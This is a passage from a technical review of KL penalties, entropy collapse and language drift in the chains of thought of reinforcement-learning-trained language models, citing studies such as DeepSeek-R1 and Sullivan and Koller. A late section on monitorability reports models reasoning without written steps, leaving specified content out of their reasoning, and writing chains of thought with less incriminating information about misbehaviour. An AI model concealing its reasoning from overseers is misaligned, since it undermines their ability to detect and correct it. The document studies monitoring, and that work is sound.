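| Repetition ratio | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

At the start, the responses averaged about 7,300 tokens, with an entropy of 1.05 and a repetition ratio of 0.001. The model trained on real tests stayed close to the starting entropy and repetition ratio, but its response length changed. The other models lost most of their variety and repeated themselves more. The accuracy of the model trained on the self-certainty measure fell from a peak of 15.2% to 9.3% by step 200.

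This is some of the best evidence that the reward can matter more than the penalty. The starting model, problems and training settings were the same, and the model trained with a sound reward remained stable without the penalty. Lower entropy directly raised the confidence rewards, so losing variety was the surest way to increase them.

Jin and colleagues then added a KL penalty with a beta of 0.005 to each of the confidence rewards:

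| Confidence reward | Final accuracy, no penalty | Final accuracy, penalty | Final length, no penalty | Final length, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% | 13.0% | 607 | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 13.9% | 12.7% | 8,100 | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9% | 14.2% | 8,000 | 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3% | 14.1% | 8,180 | 1,170 |

The penalty slowed the collapse or changed its form without preventing it. The largest improvement in the table, for self-certainty, is also the least secure, because the figure with the penalty comes from step 80 and the one without it from step 200. In the other three cases, the model without the penalty filled nearly all of the 8,192 tokens it was allowed, with almost no entropy, and the penalty turned this into short answers instead. (The paper's main results describe all four versions as shrinking by step 100, which is hard to reconcile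 with these long responses.)

A nearly deterministic model that writes until it reaches the limit may well be stuck in a loop. Jin and colleagues showed a loss of variety and some repetition, but they measured repetition with a program and printed no samples, so we can't tell from their study how the text read.

One larger model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, resisted collapse better. It scored 41.5% on the main programming benchmark when trained with self-certainty as the reward, compared with 34.6% when trained with real tests. A 7-billion-parameter coding model collapsed much as the smallest model had, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

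### Entropy in a database model

Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained models to turn questions into database queries, with a reward based mainly on whether the query returned the right rows. They tested the penalty on a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. Without it, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. In a second run, the penalty's weight, beta, was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy then fell only to 0.20, and the final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher.

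If the unit is the nat, an entropy of 0.40 corresponds to a choice between two words with probabilities of 86% and 14%, and 0.10 to a choice between 98% and 2%. The policy had nearly stopped sampling alternatives. This is a loss of variety, and it is weak evidence about readability. For this comparison, Kakkar and colleagues report entropy and accuracy but do not describe the text.

The study's larger model, with 31 billion parameters, shows that a model can be almost deterministic and still write working code. Its entropy started at 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 even with the decaying penalty, yet it produced the best queries in the study. The final system, which added a round of supervised training beforehand, ranked first among single models on its benchmark's development set.

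The gain from the penalty is also modest. The 2.09 points amount to 32 of the 1,534 test questions, and the comparison appears to use one run of each version.

### Which penalty did these studies test?

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined two common estimates of the KL divergence, both computed from the words that the policy samples. With $q$ for the reference model's probability of the sampled word divided by the policy's, they are

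$$K_1 = -\ln q, \qquad K_3 = q - 1 - \ln q$$

In the earlier three-word example, the reference model gives the words probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the policy gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. $K_1$ is then −2.20, 0.11 and 4.38, and $K_3$ is 5.80, 0.01 and 3.39. Averaged over the policy's choices, both give the correct 3.30 nats. $K_3$ is attractive because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

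A correct estimate of the distance does not guarantee a correct push. When the weights change, the estimate for a given word changes, and so does the chance of drawing that word. A program that puts the estimate in the loss, as GRPO does, accounts only for the first effect. A program that subtracts it from the reward accounts only for the second. Shah and colleagues worked out what this does in each case and then trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems:

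| Estimate and position | Average effect on the policy | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | The intended pull towards the reference | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | No pull, only noise | Unstable at some values of beta |
| $K_3$ in the reward | A distorted pull | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO | The pull of a KL divergence with the reference first | Stable |

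A badly placed penalty can cause the kind of crash it is meant to prevent. Shah and colleagues judged collapse by accuracy, so this is again evidence about training stability rather than about language.

The last row matters more for language drift. At each word, GRPO's penalty acts like a divergence with the reference model first, which penalizes odd text only lightly. Suppose the policy writes a nonsense word 10% of the time where the reference model gives it a probability of one in a million, and is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is 1.06 nats with the policy first, but only 0.11 with the reference first. GRPO's penalty is therefore a weaker safeguard against gibberish than the one OpenAI used from 2019 to 2022, and a finding that removing it makes little difference is weaker evidence about the older penalty. The Ring-Zero runs also used $K_3$ in the loss.

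The intended version also gave better results. With the 7-billion-parameter model and a beta of 0.05, $K_1$ in the reward beat $K_3$ in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For both versions, smaller values of beta gave higher accuracy on the task.

The penalty was more useful when the samples were out of date. Large training systems often save time by training the policy on texts that an earlier version of it wrote. In Shah and colleagues' tests with such samples, training was unstable without a penalty, but either of the two sound versions of the penalty stabilized it with a beta of only 0.005.

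### Anchors that move

A fixed reference model hinders training if the policy is meant to move far from it. One answer is to replace the reference periodically with a recent copy of the policy, as Tang and colleagues did every 400 steps. Shah and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

Over the 3,600 steps of the trillion-parameter model's first stage, the reference model would have been reset eight times, so for most of the run the penalty measured distance from a model that reinforcement learning had already changed. If that model had picked up odd habits, the penalty would have discouraged the policy from dropping them. Rawlik and colleagues' moving reference had the same limitation in 2010. Keeping the policy close to the pretrained model's English therefore doesn't easily explain the penalty's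 benefit in Ring-Zero, which more likely came from slowing the policy's changes and preserving its variety.

Like the clip, the corrected ratio in Ring-Zero compares the policy with the version that generated the latest samples, but it also accounts for rounding differences between the two programs. Both the ratio and the clip make each update more reliable without limiting the total drift.

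## 2025 to 2026: language drift in chains of thought

Odd language reappeared in chains of thought, which can change freely when the reward depends only on the final answer. The first prominent case was DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, which was trained with a KL penalty and mixed English and Chinese. People have since found stranger passages in the reasoning of other models. It has been hard to measure how common such passages are, and harder to show that reward training caused them.

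### Two languages in one chain of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's researchers made R1-Zero by applying GRPO to their pretrained model V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. They rewarded the model equally for correct answers and for using the required tags. They left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

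The researchers print a sample of reasoning in chatty English, in which the model writes, partway through an equation, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." But they also report that readability was poor and that some chains of thought mixed English and Chinese. They attribute the mixing to V3-Base's pretraining on several languages, especially those two.

Whether this is language drift is debatable. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too. Unlike in the negotiation agents' messages in 2017, the words keep their ordinary meanings, so someone who reads both languages can follow the argument.

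### How strong was the penalty?

The KL coefficient for R1-Zero was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from V3-Base for only the first 4% of the run. After that, any odd behavior the policy had learned before a replacement became part of the reference, as in Ring-Zero.

A short calculation shows how much movement such a coefficient allows. The policy maximises $R - \beta D$, where $R$ is its average reward and $D$ its divergence from the reference model. At the reference model itself, $D$ is zero. If training ends with a value at least as high as that starting point, then

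$$\beta D \le R - R_{\mathrm{ref}}, \quad\text{so}\quad D \le \frac{R - R_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\beta}$$

With a beta of 0.001, a one-point gain in reward can offset up to 1,000 nats of divergence from the reference model per answer. Suppose the reference model switches to Chinese at a given place in the text one time in a thousand, and the policy always does. Each switch adds 6.9 nats, so a one-point gain could offset about 145 switches in a single answer. This is only a rough estimate, because GRPO rescales the rewards and uses a different form of the penalty. The full 1,000 nats also become available again whenever the researchers replace the reference model.

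R1-Zero therefore shows that language can drift under a KL penalty, but its penalty was unlike OpenAI's earlier ones, which used coefficients of 0.02 or more and a fixed reference. DeepSeek's main text doesn't compare runs with and without the penalty, so the language mixing might have been worse without it.

### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek made two changes to get more readable reasoning from R1, the model it built for users. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Then, during reinforcement learning, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

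When the target language is English, a 1,000-word chain of thought with 100 Chinese words gets a language reward of 0.9. Replacing those words with English ones raises the reward by 0.1. If a correct answer is worth one point, this adds as much expected reward as raising the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points. The researchers report that the language reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer text they can read.

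This reward doesn't depend on whether the text makes sense. "Balls have zero to me to me to me" would get the maximum score because every word is English. The supervised examples probably did more to keep the sentences coherent.

Small training steps are a less likely explanation for R1's readability. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clip parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so a word's probability could grow elevenfold before the clip had any effect. But the low learning rate still kept individual updates small.

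The researchers had been sampling at a temperature of 1, which means drawing words exactly according to the model's probabilities. In the second stage, this produced incoherent text, so they lowered the temperature to 0.7, which makes likely words more likely and rare words rarer. The model had already been through large-scale pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and a first stage with a KL penalty, but these evidently weren't enough to prevent incoherent text at a temperature of 1.

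### The illegible R1 that depended on its host

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that several reasoning models wrote nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. In one test, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o scored each chain of thought for illegibility, and R1 averaged 4.30.

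R1's weights are public, so many companies host it. Jose's requests had all gone to one called Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same code with a different host, Novita:

| Host | Mean illegibility | Scores of 3 or more | Scores of 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.31 | 79.3% | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
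| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 33% | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. No chain of thought from Novita scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none that was meaningfully illegible. Both hosts were supposed to use the same weights and apparently stored them at the same reduced precision, so something about how Targon ran the model seems to have garbled its text. DeepSeek itself no longer offers R1, so the hosts' outputs can't be checked against an official version.

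Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jose added that the grader had also given high scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Training therefore did not cause most of the extreme illegibility reported for R1, so that illegibility was not language drift. Jose thought, without being confident, that the results for a Qwen model depended less on the host.

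Sullivan and Koller still cite another of Jose's results. They report that accuracy fell considerably when Jose removed the illegible passages, and they take this as a sign that the models could use text that people couldn't read. The rerun complicates this interpretation, since 42 of Targon's 60 least legible chains of thought led to wrong answers. On questions where Targon's three attempts averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

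These findings are compatible because, as Jose points out, an illegible passage may be better than no passage and still worse than a readable one. It might also contain a few useful facts, or the model might do badly with any text that has parts missing. Deleting the same amount of readable text would help distinguish these possibilities. In a further test, Jose took 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness.

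### "Ear illusions"

Some samples from OpenAI's models are much harder to dismiss as mixed languages or difficult prose. METR, which evaluates AI models, found one in GPT-5's internal reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller reprint it. It contains "But forging above", some stray quotation marks and the sentence "Ear illusions.", then continues without any transition to "Now final code steps:".

A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about chains of thought, quotes a similar line from o3, an earlier OpenAI model: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that o3 wrote this way because such language was more efficient than English, since an efficient code would hardly repeat a word. On this view, o3's language drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

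That explanation fits the chance drift expected when the reward ignores form, but a strange sample isn't enough to establish it. The strangeness also doesn't prove that the text is useless. Sullivan and Koller cite work in which researchers prompted language models to compress text into a form that people couldn't read, and the models still recovered nearly all the information. A first test would be to delete single words from a passage like GPT-5's and check whether the resulting code changes. The samples also lack the training details needed to connect them to a KL penalty.

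Milder oddities have spread to text meant for people. Sullivan and Koller mention "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models, and give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Some users now tell their models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English. Claudish resembles drift, but it could equally come from supervised examples or from raters who liked terse answers.

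### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller measure drift by the KL divergence with human language as the first argument, taken over the chain of thought and the answer together. They prove three theorems about this measure.

The first is that drift has no upper limit when the reward checks only the final answer. The proof mixes the starting model $\pi_0$ with a policy $\pi^*$ that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write and then gives the best answer:

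$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \frac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^*$$

The mixture's average reward is never below the starting model's. As $n$ grows, all other chains of thought become vanishingly rare and the divergence rises without limit, but slowly. If the starting model wrote exactly like a person, a mixture with 99.9% nonsense would have drifted by only $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

The proof goes from the starting model to the mixture in a single step, without a training algorithm. It shows that the reward permits drift, and the same argument would show that the reward permits a model to do all its reasoning in Latin. Experiments are needed to find out how likely drift is.

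The second theorem, which gives a finite limit for supervised training, assumes that the loss never rises above its starting value. The limit can be very large, because it depends on the largest ratio, across all possible solutions, of a solution's probability in human language to its probability in the distribution behind the training data. If people write some solution one time in a thousand and the training distribution gives it a probability of one in a billion, the limit is at least about a million nats. The theorem therefore shows a difference in principle between the two kinds of training, but it doesn't guarantee that either will produce readable text.

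The third result is that for any cap on drift, some policy that exceeds the cap earns a higher average reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't prevent drift without giving up performance, and they warn that this may make the reasoning of future models impossible to monitor.

But a policy can satisfy this theorem without writing a single odd sentence. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does has moved away from human language by this definition. Suppose people answer correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write, and a model reproduces their reasoning perfectly but errs with probability $e$. Its drift is

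$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-e} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{e}$$

| Error rate $e$ | Drift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 nats |
| One in a million | 1.06 nats |
| Zero | Infinite |

In this example, capping drift at 1.06 nats would make the model lose one correct answer in a million. It can lose many more on a task where people usually fail, but Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how many.

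They do notice that the answers alone can satisfy it. They reply that on very hard problems, people mostly write wrong reasoning followed by wrong answers. If a model kept the reasoning and changed only the answers, the words of the reasoning would have to mean something new. But the model could instead write correct reasoning that people seldom think of, in ordinary English. That reasoning would be improbable as human text but perfectly readable, much as Lewis and colleagues' negotiators became less predictable when they changed their bargaining strategy.

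R1 lost accuracy when it was trained with a language reward, and Sullivan and Koller cite this loss as consistent with the theorem. The loss is consistent with it, but the theorem concerns the best possible policy, while DeepSeek measured the policy that one training procedure reached. Any extra reward can lower the accuracy that training reaches, even when a readable policy exists that would lose no accuracy.

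None of the theorems includes a KL penalty. By the earlier calculation, adding one with a fixed reference model and a reward of 0 or 1 would limit the divergence, measured with the policy first, to $1/\beta$. Drift as Sullivan and Koller define it could still grow without limit, because a policy can almost stop using a phrasing that people use 1% of the time while adding about 0.01 nats to the penalized divergence.

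### Can another model follow the reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller trained three small pretrained models, a Llama and a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters each and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. They trained each model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using either supervised examples or DAPO with a reward for correct answers. They ran each method on each model with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

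Since nobody can calculate a divergence from human language, they measured whether other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to nine tenths of the way through. Three small chat models then read each fragment without the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. For example, a reader can guess 16 from a fragment that lists notebooks at $12 and pens at $4, before the total appears.

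Each legibility figure in the table is the area between two curves, one for the reward-trained model and one for the supervised model. A negative figure means readers followed the reward-trained model less well.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, by last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy before training, by first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
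| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility gap, versions matched for accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gap when other seeds do the reading, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The two accuracies before training are based on the last answer the program found in each output. The pretrained models kept writing and answering new problems after the first, until they ran out of space. The second row counts cases where the model's first answer was right and a later one replaced it.

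So Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and roughly two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few and had to learn more. Sullivan and Koller explain the difference by saying that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. A model that can already do the task only has to bring out what it knows, and RL's Razor suggests it will stay close to its starting point.

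They also tested whether the models used their reasoning by swapping in a chain of thought from another problem. The probability of the model's original answer usually fell sharply, by between 0.34 and 0.92 on average in the reward-trained runs they list, so the answers depended at least partly on the reasoning.

### New tasks or weaker models?

The data fit another explanation equally well, which is that reasoning deteriorates more in weaker models. Qwen was the strongest model from the start, and Sullivan and Koller judged how new the task was by how badly a model did on it, so their experiment can't separate the novelty of the task from the weakness of the model. To separate them, one could train Llama on a task it can already do and Qwen on one it can't. If Llama's reasoning stayed clear and Qwen's deteriorated, novelty would be the better explanation.

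Judging by their scores, the task was newer to Gemma than to Llama, yet Gemma's legibility gap was smaller. Sullivan and Koller reply that a model that almost never succeeds receives few useful updates and so can't change much. This is reasonable, but their account then predicts little drift on very easy or very hard tasks and more in between, and three models are too few to test that.

The comparison with supervised training also lacks a baseline, because Sullivan and Koller did not report legibility for the untrained models. The supervised models learned to imitate human solutions to these same problems, which may have made their reasoning easier to follow than it was before training. Part of the gap could therefore come from improvement in the supervised models, and it is possible that reward training did not change the language.

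Some "illegible" reasoning may just be wrong. One reward-trained Llama confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. The paper presents this as a change in what the words refer to, but a model that gets 23% of school problems right will sometimes confuse prices while writing ordinary English. Matching the two versions for accuracy helps, though they could still make different kinds of mistake.

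The size of the effect is also uncertain because an area depends on the units of the axis. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 0.9, Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of 27 percentage points. If each tenth counts as one unit, the average gap is less than three points.

In the last row of the table, the readers were other runs of the same model with the same kind of training. Llama and Gemma runs understood each other less well after reward training than after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, as would happen if the drift were due to chance. But the supervised runs had all been trained to copy the same human solutions, which would already make them somewhat able to understand each other.

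This is still the most direct study of drift when the reward depends on a checked answer, and its findings are in the direction its hypothesis predicts. It covers one dataset, very small models and answers of at most 256 tokens. The drift was much milder than in the GPT-5 sample. The reward-trained runs used DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and Sullivan and Koller did not run a version with one.

### Illegible reasoning and missing reasoning

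*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility from coverage, which discussions of readable reasoning often merge. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. "Ear illusions" is a failure of legibility. A model that works out a hard sum internally and writes only "The answer is 42" produces legible text with poor coverage.

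Developers care about both because they monitor chains of thought for misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Bengio, Bloom and colleagues call such monitoring a useful but imperfect opportunity. According to Sullivan and Koller, the paper had already suggested informally that training on outcomes might remove the incentive to write legibly.

The early measurements were reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make reasoning harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had difficulty controlling what their reasoning revealed.

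By the end of 2026, monitorability had declined, mainly in coverage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its results in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. A news report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

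Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Both results concern what the models write down, and neither shows that the text had become harder to read.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) traced the same two abilities to different stages of training. Models reason better without written steps when their pretrained base predicts text better, and some architectural changes add to this. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence that models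 that predict the next word better also do more unwritten reasoning.

Better pretraining therefore plausibly makes word salad less likely, but it may also let the model skip steps that a weaker one would have to write out. Readers would then see shorter, cleaner reasoning but learn less from it.

According to OpenAI's account of Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chains of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. This related decline can also occur when the prose is flawless.

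Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They and their colleagues tested it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing it, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward alone doesn't guarantee legibility, because a private code can be as informative as English. But the result is a reason not to treat Sullivan and Koller's third theorem as a forecast.

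### Bob and Alice compared with R1-Zero

Reasoning models are closer to the negotiation agents of 2017 than to that year's summarizers, because their reward doesn't depend on how the chain of thought is worded, whereas the summarizers' reward favoured fragments. The same model writes and reads the chain of thought, so writer and reader change together, as the two negotiation agents did when both were learning.

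The final answers mostly did not drift, because a program has to recognise them and, in models built for the public, people or reward models also judge them. DeepSeek's remedies for drift in the reasoning resemble older ones. Its supervised examples served the same purpose as Lewis and colleagues' human dialogues, and its language reward, like the language-model reward in the translation game, depended on the form of the text and not its meaning.

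R1-Zero's language drifted much more slowly than that of Facebook's agents, which had drifted out of English after thousands of conversations. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each of its 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million, under a reward that also ignored sentence form, and it ended up mixing two human languages. The number of samples is only a rough measure of training pressure, because DeepSeek's learning rate was 0.000003 and Facebook's was 0.1. Still, a reward that ignores form was evidently not enough to destroy the language of a large pretrained model within a run of that length.
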